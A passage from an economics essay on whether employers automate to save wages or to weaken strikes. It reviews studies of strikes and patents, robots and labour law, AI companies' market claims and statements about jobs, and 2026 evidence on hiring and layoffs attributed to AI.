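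Gantt proposes that if an employer decides to automate during an economic strike, the law should presume the decision is retaliatory. The employer would then have to prove a business reason. It could show that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology had improved so much during the strike that machines had become cheaper than workers.

The hardest case is an employer who argues that the strike itself proved that people cost more than machines. Gantt would require the employer to show exactly how the strike raised its costs and why automation made more sense after it than before. This is the close case under the decision rule, where only the expected cost of strikes justifies the machine. The employer has a real economic reason, but that reason is the chance that its workers will use a right the law protects. The remark in *Fleetwood* about reasons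 unrelated to labour relations suggests that this should not count, while the emphasis in *Mackay* on keeping the business going suggests that it might.

The proposal would also do little about employers who plan ahead. News International had its plant running before anyone went on strike, and under Gantt's test, early automation would help an employer's defence. McCormick would also have escaped liability, because he took the moulders back before his machines arrived and so had not refused to reinstate anyone.

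## Whether strikes and strong unions lead to more automation: the statistics

Historians remember disputes like those at McCormick and Wapping partly because machines played a part in them, so strikes that owners settled without buying machines are easier to overlook. To find out whether strikes and strong unions usually lead to more automation, economists have looked for links between strikes and patents in the Industrial Revolution, and between robots and wages, ageing and labour law since the 1990s. Most of these studies find a positive link, but it is harder to tell from them whether owners wanted to weaken unions or only to save money.

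### Strike reports and patents, 1790 to 1849

Aurich and Dittmar collected more than 500 reports of strikes from The Times and sorted them into 21 industries. They then compared the number of reports in each industry and year with the number of English patents for that industry. In simplified form, their equation is

log(expected patents) = α × strike reports + industry effect + year effect

The industry effect accounts for some industries always patenting more than others, and the year effect accounts for wars, slumps and anything else that affected every industry at once. If α is 0.02, each extra report is associated with about 2% more patents.

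Over the whole period, an extra report went with 1.2% more patents in most industries and 2.3% more in textiles. A stricter version of the equation compares only years within the same industry and decade, so that slow changes, such as the growth of engineering skill, cannot create the link. Splitting those results at 1824, when Parliament legalised unions, gives these figures:

| Extra patents per strike report | 1790–1823 | 1824–1849 |
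|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Other industries | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The effect in textiles after 1824 is large. In a year that would otherwise have had 50 textile patents, ten more strike reports would be associated with about 23 more patents.

Aurich and Dittmar emphasise how much the link between strikes and patents grew in textiles relative to other industries. They give this as 7.6% per report in their introduction, although their main estimates are 5% and 6%. In the stricter version, which gives the 6%, only 2 points come from the link growing stronger in textiles. The other 4 come from it nearly disappearing in other industries. They argue that the ban on unions had affected textile workers most, so legalisation changed most for them. This could explain why the link grew in textiles, but not why it nearly disappeared elsewhere.

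The timing suggests that strikes led to patents and not the reverse. Patents rose in the year of a strike and the year after, but not in the year before. A patented machine could still cause a strike years later, when owners installed it. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo looked for that effect in early twentieth-century Sweden in *More Power to the People*. They found that strikes increased after electricity arrived, mostly because workers in growing industries were in a better position to demand more.

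Strikes and patents might also have risen together because trade was good. Green (1998), in *Lines of Conflict*, counted 294 labour disputes in London between 1790 and 1870 and found that they roughly followed the business cycle. Owners also have more money to spend on machinery when trade is good. Aurich and Dittmar therefore controlled for current output and output over the previous five years in the seven industries with usable figures. The extra link between strikes and patents in textiles after 1824 barely changed.

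When they added wages, the extra link was 8% or 9%, but they had wage figures for only four industries, which is too few for a reliable margin of error. Apart from strikes, a 1% rise in wages went with about 1.3% more patents later. Strikes therefore seem to have encouraged invention beyond the effect of high wages, as Rosenberg's idea of a focusing device would predict.

Newspaper reports are an imperfect measure of strikes. The Times wrote for businessmen and missed many small disputes, and a long strike covered in several articles counts for more than several short strikes. If the paper missed strikes at random, the true link is probably stronger than the estimate. Aurich and Dittmar reply that they want to measure the news that reached owners and inventors, and that a business newspaper is a good source for this.

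Patents are an imperfect measure of invention too. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, studied 759 mechanics and engineers and found that more than 40% never took out a patent. They also warned against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from textiles. An inventor who hears that mill owners are worried about strikes may patent a device that was already finished, in which case the strike changed only the date of the patent. Few patents of the period show whether the invention saved labour, so the count for a strike year could include a new dye as well as a new loom.

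Aurich and Dittmar checked whether the extra patents were trivial, using a quality index based on how often later reference works mentioned each patent. After 1824, the additional link in textiles was stronger for patents in the top quarter than for those in the bottom half, but they found no link for the top 5%. The self-acting mule is so famous that it probably belongs in the top 5%. If so, it was not typical, because strikes usually produced useful but less important improvements.

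*Labor Market Conflict and Technical Change* (Dittmar 2025), a later version of the research presented at a seminar in December 2025, reports that textile patents more than doubled after Parliament legalised unions. Parliament had expected legalisation to weaken unions, so it was probably not responding to a coming wave of inventions. But the result comes from comparing patents before and after a single date, so anything else that encouraged textile inventors in the mid-1820s could account for part of the increase.

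### Which workers the inventions affected

Aurich and Dittmar matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs. Before 1824, workers in 13 of these jobs had a union or a friendly society, a mutual insurance club that often served as one. After 1824, patents shifted towards the other 25 jobs, and shifted more in years with more strikes. If owners wanted to escape organised workers, patents might be expected to shift the other way.

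They interpret this as a move towards machines that less organised workers could run. A better machine for a girl in the preparation room can reduce the need for skilled men elsewhere in the mill. But an invention that affects a job may help the worker or replace them, and a count of patents doesn't separate the two.

Wages support the interpretation that the new machines mainly replaced organised, skilled workers. In cotton factories, pay for the jobs that had been better paid before 1824 fell by more than 25% relative to pay for other jobs. If the machines had mainly replaced unorganised workers, those workers' pay should have fallen relative to that of skilled workers. Jobs that first appear in the records after 1824 paid about 10 shillings a week, half as much as older jobs. No surviving records show how many people did each job, so nobody can calculate how much owners saved.

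Aurich and Dittmar also report that strikes in a particular job led to more patents for that job, especially after 1824. This pattern more closely matches what Fairbairn did when his boilermakers stopped work.

### Wages, ageing and automation since the 1990s

Modern data make it easier to study wages and shortages separately from strikes. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, asked whether machine makers invent more labour-saving equipment when their customers' wages rise. They searched European patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control" to find technical categories where automation was common. They then counted every machinery patent in those categories as automation, including patents that did not contain the words.

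They studied 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011, using wages in 41 countries. They used the countries where each firm had patented its machines before the period began to estimate where it sold them. For example, if a firm had 60% of its earlier patents in Germany and 40% in the United States, and low-skilled wages rose by 5% in Germany but did not change in the United States, the firm's customers would face an average wage rise of about 3%. They then compared this figure with the firm's patents two years later.

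A 1% rise in low-skill wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents. The same firms' patents for non-automation machinery did not respond to wages. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised both kinds, so the difference is good evidence that firms were responding to the cost of labour.

Germany's Hartz reforms provided a test in the other direction. Introduced between 2003 and 2005, they increased the supply of labour and reduced its cost, especially for low-skilled workers. Foreign machine makers that depended more on the German market then produced fewer automation patents than those that depended on it less. Like Roberts's firm in the 1820s, these firms were inventing for other employers, and had no dispute of their own with German workers. Cheaper labour made their machines less attractive to buyers.

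Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, studied an unplanned shortage of workers. Factories rely on young and middle-aged people for manual work, and these workers become scarcer as a population ages. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared ageing with the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, using forecasts for the later years because an owner expects a robot to last about 12 years.

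In "Demographics and Automation", a rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers went with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average country added about three per thousand between 1993 and 2014. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States had 8.4. The paper estimates that the gap in robot adoption would have been half as large if the United States had been ageing as fast as Germany.

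Robots might also affect ageing, for example if young people leave a country where machines have taken the factory jobs. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which robots adopted decades later could not have affected. The estimate hardly changed. Ageing countries also imported more of other automated machines, but not more computers or hand-operated machine tools. Like California's tomato growers, employers bought machines to replace workers who had become scarce, without a strike prompting them.

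### Unions, labour law and robots

Countries where more workers bargained through unions also installed more robots, after allowing for ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention this only in passing and suppose that unions raised the cost of labour. Presidente (2023) made it the main question of *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* and found that labour-friendly institutions explained a substantial share of the differences in robot investment between countries. The link was stronger in industries with high sunk costs, which an owner cannot recover by selling up.

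Presidente's explanation is what economists call holdup. Suppose an owner spends 100 million on a factory and needs to earn 10%, or 10 million, a year on it. Once built, the factory would sell for only 40 million, so the owner will keep it open as long as it earns more than about 4 million a year. A strong union can therefore claim up to 6 million a year in higher wages without causing the owner to close the factory. An owner who expects this may install robots to have fewer workers to bargain with.

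This is a form of the control motive. Unions have a larger effect on robot use where owners have more money tied up in sunk costs, and this is better evidence of the motive than the overall link between unions and robots, because higher wages alone less obviously explain the difference. But industries with high sunk costs, such as car making, also tend to do the heavy, repetitive work that suits robots. Robots are also a sunk cost, so the few workers who maintain them may each gain more bargaining power.

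Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) found the opposite for laws that protect workers against dismissal. In 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016, stronger protection went with fewer robots. In the decision rule, a machine saves the wage W only if the owner can stop paying it. If dismissing a worker is slow or expensive, the owner pays for both the worker and the machine for a time. Strong dismissal laws can therefore make automation less attractive even though strong unions, which may also count as labour-friendly, can make it more attractive.

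This distinction does not resolve the question, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment protection went with more robots in their larger group of countries. With 19 or even 60 countries, a result can depend on which ones are included and on how researchers score each country's laws.

Comparing workplaces avoids some of these problems. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, in *Robots and Worker Voice*, used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representation, such as a works council or a union delegation, were more likely to use robots. But this link may reflect cooperation, because a works council may help an employer introduce robots by agreeing on retraining and new shifts.

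### Why a positive link does not reveal the motive

In the example used for the decision rule, the machine cost 4.3 million a year and the workers 4.0 million. If a union wins the workers a 10% rise, they cost 4.4 million and the machine is cheaper. The owner may then buy it without fearing a strike or wanting to weaken the union. In the statistics, this owner looks the same as one who wanted to break the union.

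Unions and robots can also appear together without either causing the other. Large factories with standardised work are easier to unionise and automate than small workshops. Researchers can control for industry and factory size, but they cannot easily measure how simple a particular job is to automate.

The evidence for a wage motive is therefore stronger than the evidence for a control motive. Hémous and colleagues tracked wage changes across many countries and showed that only automation patents responded. To isolate a control motive, researchers would need a change in the risk of strikes that did not also affect wages. The legalisation of unions in 1824 comes closest, but unions also affect the wages that owners expect to pay, so an owner who bought a machine after 1824 might have feared wage claims more than strikes.

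A strong motive to automate may also not show up in the statistics when a machine is difficult to adopt. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half the workforce. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T began to install them widely only around 1920 and did not replace its last manual exchange until the late 1970s. The operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T also had to change its equipment, billing and telephone numbers. At first, automatic switching was worth its cost only in large cities. Someone studying AT&T in 1910 would have found a very large wage bill and very little automation.

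There is far less statistical evidence about AI. According to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, Hémous and colleagues have called for research into whether rising pay for highly skilled workers encourages AI. Their results for machinery may not apply to it. Higher pay for skilled workers reduced automation patents by about as much as higher pay for low-skilled workers increased them, probably because factories need skilled people to install and run the machines. But AI can do some skilled work, so higher pay for skilled workers could make employers more eager to buy it.

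## What AI companies tell investors and the public they are building

The founders of AI companies have written about their aims in charters, essays and a prospectus, whereas the mill owners of 1824 left no first-hand account of what they wanted from Roberts. In April 2018 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, issued a charter committing it to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

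The definition describes automation rather than augmentation, because an autonomous system does the task itself. It does not quite describe general substitution, because it covers only most paid work and sets no limit on cost. A system that outperforms an accountant may still cost more than hiring one.

OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory in 2018 and had nothing to sell to employers, so its definition of artificial general intelligence may have started as a test of capability rather than a business plan. The laboratory needed some way to judge whether a machine was as capable as a person, and paid work covers a wide range of skills. But whatever the founders intended, a company that meets the definition will have a product that can replace most of the people employers now pay.

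### Mechanize and the world's wages

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, in 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise office tasks, and sells them to the companies that train the models. To show investors how large the market was, the founders added up wages, which came to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

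A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the same case more generally in 2025, saying that software companies were now targeting the labour market. If an employer pays a clerk $50,000 a year and spends $1,000 on the clerk's software, a company that sells a replacement for the clerk can compete for the $50,000, rather than the $1,000 available to a company that sells tools.

Mechanize's founders also argue, in a 2025 essay, that full automation is inevitable. They say people discover what physics and economics allow more than they steer technology. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made independently and similar tools that distant civilisations developed without contact. They think companies and countries that limit AI to helping workers will lose to those that let it replace workers. They conclude that people can choose only whether automation comes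 sooner or later. They want it sooner because they expect it to make people far richer and speed up medical progress.

The self-acting mule fits the first part of this argument, since de Jongh patented a version on the same day as Roberts. But other cases suggest that people have more choice than Mechanize allows. General Electric had two workable ways to automate machine tools, and public money helped decide which one survived. AT&T took about sixty years to replace all its manual exchanges after it began installing automatic ones. A delay that long lets most workers retire before their jobs disappear, so the choice of when to automate matters a great deal to them. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in making this argument, because customers and investors are more likely to pay for automation if they think nobody can stop it.

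Besiroglu's answer to how people would live without wages is that they also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare. Most people own too little to live on rents and dividends, so they would depend on what governments decide to pay.

### Anthropic's $30 trillion market

In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would probably tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, explains that Anthropic reached the figure by considering all the work that AI models could complete, so it includes human labour as well as spending on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares,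 together had revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before.

The report relied on unnamed people who knew about Anthropic's plans. Alex Brunicki, an investor at another firm, Backed VC, gave an outsider's interpretation of the reasoning in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026). He said that because Claude can now write code from start to finish, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The $30 trillion could also include work that a model completes for a lawyer who keeps her job, so the figure alone does not show how many workers Anthropic expects its customers to replace.

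Companies use these estimates to persuade investors that they have room to grow. A forecast would need at least three more numbers:

revenue = value of the work × share that employers give to AI × price as a fraction of the wage × the company's share of sales

Suppose employers gave AI half of the $30 trillion of work, paid a tenth of the wages it replaced, and bought 30% of that AI work from Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue from it would be $450 billion a year, or 1.5% of the estimate. These fractions are illustrative, but the price is likely to matter most. Under the decision rule, an employer will pay up to the wage plus the expected cost of strikes. Competition between AI companies can push the price far below that, and Brunicki expects pressure from cheaper models designed for particular industries. But employers may buy much more work once it is cheap, so their spending could exceed today's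 wages.

Some analysts dismissed the figure, including Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter and called it absurd because the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. World output of about $120 trillion is a fairer comparison because Anthropic also sells abroad, but a quarter of world output is still an enormous amount for one company to describe as its market. When Uber sold shares in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion, which it reached by valuing every mile that people travel by car or public transport.

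### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing a week later put revenue for the first nine months at $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of $30 trillion.

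Anthropic reportedly hopes for annual sales of nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade, which would be less than 1% of the $30 trillion market estimate. Brunicki thinks professional investors will look at targets like this one and treat the market estimate as a mission statement, while small investors may take the estimate at face value.

The prospectus also states a purpose unrelated to wages. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that it wants to help humankind through this technological change safely, "open new frontiers of discovery, and bring forth an age of miracles". Investors can hardly sue over a stated aim as they can over a false revenue figure, so this statement is not much better evidence of motive than a speech.

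Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors. This is a fair criticism of what the law requires companies to disclose, but the omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders think about workers, because companies write prospectuses for potential shareholders.

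In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for how AI could affect workers and the economy, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. In the first, AI helps workers and matters about as much as the internet did. In the second, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, the economy grows at twice its normal rate, and knowledge workers' wages stall while everyone else's rise. In the third, AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work. Anthropic could sell its products in all three, but only in the third would its market come close to the full value of the work.

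### What Altman and Amodei said about jobs

On 11 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference held by the investment company BlackRock that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He added that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, goes further than Altman did, since his remark was conditional.

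Altman was describing workers losing bargaining power. If a machine can do the job for less money, an employer loses little when workers refuse to do it. Ure promised manufacturers this result and celebrated it. Altman presented it to investors as a problem without an agreed solution, so his remark shows that he foresaw the effect but not that he wanted it.

In the same talk he said that OpenAI wanted to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity, and make it "too cheap to meter". This is hard to reconcile with market estimates based on wages. If AI became that cheap, AI companies would collect very little of the wages it replaced. Most of the savings would go to employers or, if they had to compete on price, to their customers.

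Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both sounded less worried about jobs in May 2026. Altman told the head of an Australian bank that he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei had warned a year earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Now he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about $1 trillion.

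Amodei's argument works only if customers want much more of the product. If 100 lawyers each become ten times as productive, their firm needs ten times as much legal work to keep them all busy. If clients buy only three times as much, the firm needs 30 lawyers. Lower prices usually attract more customers, as they did for cloth in the nineteenth century, but nothing guarantees a tenfold increase. The argument also no longer applies if AI later learns to do the remaining 10% of the work.

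The share offerings may have influenced what the two men said, but the direction is not obvious. An investor who believes in a $30 trillion market should welcome the news that AI will replace many workers. Reassurance about jobs is more useful with politicians, the public and customers' employees, whose opposition could also hurt the share price. Altman may simply have changed his mind, since he was describing what had happened so far and said the risk remained.

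Anthropic did not change its message entirely. In the week of Altman's interview, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* therefore describes the two companies as moving apart, while Rogelberg describes both as retreating. Olah's warning is hard to explain as an attempt to calm the public before a share sale.

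### The other reasons they give

Some AI founders wanted to build intelligent machines long before they had anything to sell to employers. Demis Hassabis, who studied neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, described the company's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In 2015, a New Yorker writer asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, why he continued despite his fears about its use. He replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This answer is more believable than a mission statement because Hinton had little to gain from it.

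Scientific and medical progress is one of the companies' motives, and they have taken some expensive steps toward it. In 2022, Google-owned DeepMind published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins and let anyone use them for free. This helped biologists but did not replace a large number of paid workers. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

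A company that cared only about medicine could build specialised systems like DeepMind's without automating office work. AI companies can reasonably reply that general systems can do both research and office work, and that research is expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or almost twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with bills that large needs customers who spend a great deal, and employers spend more on wages than on almost anything else. Founders who care mainly about science may therefore end up selling replacements for workers to fund their research.

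Anthropic gives safety as its reason for existing. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who take its dangers seriously should be among those building it. That argument would justify building the same products as a company that wanted only profit, so we can't judge the founders' sincerity from the products. Their willingness to give up money or control would be better evidence.

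Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people could include workers whom its customers replace, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of its directors. But Mowshowitz thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and he notes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

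AI companies also cite rivalry with China. OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to help American AI prevail over systems built under the Chinese Communist Party, and Amodei has argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. OpenAI's leaders and Amodei may believe that democracies would be in danger if China led in AI. The policies would also help their companies by weakening Chinese competitors or discouraging the US government from restricting American ones. The motive of competing with China resembles the British government's motive at Enfield, where officials wanted weapons and cared about the craftsmen mainly because the craftsmen could interrupt the supply.

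In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, which owns Facebook, wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals, whereas others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people to live on a dole. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising to consumers, so it has less need to sell replacements for workers. But an AI assistant for consumers that can plan a trip or write a contract may take work from a travel agent or a lawyer.

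### Selling to other employers

In these statements, AI companies resemble Roberts's firm or Blackwelder, which made the tomato harvester, rather than the mill owners or McCormick, because they sell other employers a substitute for labour. A seller profits whether its customers want lower wages, fewer strikes or a replacement for staff they could not find, so its market estimate mostly reflects what it thinks customers will pay for, rather than why they want it.

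The mill owners came to Roberts three times before he agreed to build their machine, while OpenAI and Anthropic developed theirs first and then looked for buyers. Roberts also sold a machine that the owner kept, whereas AI companies mostly charge for use. An employer who rents AI has less money sunk in it than McCormick had in his moulding machines, so workers who later offered to do the job for less would have a better chance of getting it back. The employer also depends on a supplier that can raise the price.

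AI companies plan to automate some of their own employees' work. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI do the research that improves AI. Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. It also warned that some of its employees, who numbered 5,300 in September 2026, might leave if they decided it was not living up to its values. Researchers who can threaten to leave have bargaining power, and automating research would reduce it, but Anthropic gives speed as its reason for doing so.

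OpenAI's charter and Mechanize's launch announcement do not mention strikes. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI sales agents, came closer to doing so in 2024, when it put up billboards telling employers to "Stop Hiring Humans" and promising that its agents would not complain about work-life balance. The billboards appealed to employers tired of workers' demands, but not specifically of strikes. Artisan's chief executive later said the slogan was meant to attract attention and that the company was itself hiring people.

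AI companies have reason to talk about wages rather than strikes, because only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the office workers whose tasks the companies have targeted first rarely strike. In the decision rule, p × S is close to zero for most of these customers, and nearly all of the saving comes from W. The electricians and builders who construct data centres are probably the workers most able to delay the AI companies themselves. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI has responded to the shortage of these workers by partnering with their unions to train more.

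Public statements are also a poor place to look for a control motive. McCormick, the buyer, raised his trouble with the moulders in a private letter to the machine's maker. A company selling AI to a port or a film studio could likewise discuss strikes privately with its customer, without mentioning them in advertisements that the customer's workers would read.

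## What employers have done with AI, and what would differ if it could do every job

AI companies measure their market by the wages their products could replace. By late 2026, about a quarter of American workplaces used AI, but employers had dismissed relatively few people because of it. Employers in some countries did seem to be hiring fewer beginners for office jobs.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

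The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed group of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks, then compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

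Employment grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI, so there was no sign of mass job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. That left 19% fewer young workers in the exposed groups than if those groups had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly cut back on hiring young people and had not pushed out those they already employed.

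Some details point towards AI as a cause. Young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where they use it for help. The gap also kept widening in 2026, long after American interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, and worse at what they learn on the job.

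They do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. It also shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires. This shrinkage is hard to interpret, because if AI mainly replaces what graduates know, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the diagnosis flawed when an earlier version of the research put the decline at 16%.

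The French evidence is similar but milder. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended as well, and employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Employers have fewer posts to fill when staff leave less often, so some of the fall in hiring may have had nothing to do with AI.

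The pattern in Canada is almost the opposite. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job losses. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI and from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. The proportional drop was almost three times as large in the jobs with little exposure.

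In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe, so Norway should have been one of the first places to show an effect. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. AI probably accounts for part of the American gap, but the Canadian and Norwegian figures would be hard to explain if it were closing off office careers everywhere.

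### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, and new claims for unemployment benefit that autumn were at their lowest level on record (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

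Goldman included only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it missed hiring freezes and teams that shrank as people left. Using its own model, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

The count can also be too high, because employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts it didn't cause. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are weak, can present a cut as modernisation. Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic, and The Globe and Mail notes that Amazon has admitted it was reversing that excess hiring. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding jobs rose above 5% around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5% before ChatGPT could have had any effect, so most of the fall between 2021 and 2026 happened too early to be attributed to AI.

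Employers may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that the money for the eliminated jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. AI can therefore be a reason for a layoff even when the employer has not automated the work.

The reasons employers give for job cuts can change quickly. According to Challenger, employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, but a few large companies may account for the peak, or employers may have found other explanations more convenient. Some employers keep quiet about AI to avoid an outcry.

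Jobs could still be lost to AI even though layoffs are low in 2026. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and he estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. When orders fall, an owner loses less output by stopping to reorganise the work, and has to cut costs anyway.

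### The posts that Yale left unfilled

UNITE HERE Local 34, the union for nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, published a report in October 2026 on how an employer can shed jobs without dismissing anyone. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) summarises the report in People's World, a socialist newspaper. In late 2024 Yale released Clarity, a platform that lets staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The union argues that managers now don't replace people who retire or quit, and expect the remaining staff to use AI to cope. The union calls this "passive automation". One member told a rally that she was doing work that three people used to do.

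Leaving vacancies unfilled can shrink a workforce quickly. Suppose that 10% of an office of 100 people leave each year and the employer replaces only half of them. After five years about 77 people remain, and none of the lost jobs would appear in Goldman's count. The employer pays no redundancy money, and no single event prompts the staff to strike. The people who lose most are those who would have been hired, and they are not in the union.

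It is less certain that AI caused the losses at Yale. The union's membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and then dropped sharply. That summer Yale paused hiring as it prepared for a higher federal tax on its endowment, and the pause would have left posts empty even without AI. The union also published its report during contract talks, when it had an incentive to describe the staff as overworked. Yale maintains that using AI is voluntary.

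The report is more convincing about what happened to individual jobs. Tamera Sternberger, who helps run fundraising at Yale, used to spend at least half her time writing and editing appeals to donors. Her managers now produce most of this text by prompting AI, and she spends her days moving equipment and setting up rooms.

### Saved wages or fewer strikes

UPS drivers and package handlers came close to a national strike in 2023. Early the next year, the company announced 12,000 job cuts, the most in its history, and its chief executive said AI had helped make them possible. According to New Labor Forum's *How the U.S. Labor Movement Is Confronting AI*, most of the cuts fell on managers, who had no union. One saving came from letting salespeople write proposals without asking pricing experts. An employer buying AI mainly to escape strikes would probably have started with the drivers and package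 handlers, whose strikes hurt most.

Most of the other workers exposed to AI are office staff who seldom strike, so saving wages explains far more of what employers have done than avoiding strikes does. In one American study of call centres, agents who used AI handled 14.2% more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, 88 agents with AI can do the work of 100 without it, and the employer saves 12 wages even if the agents were never likely to strike.

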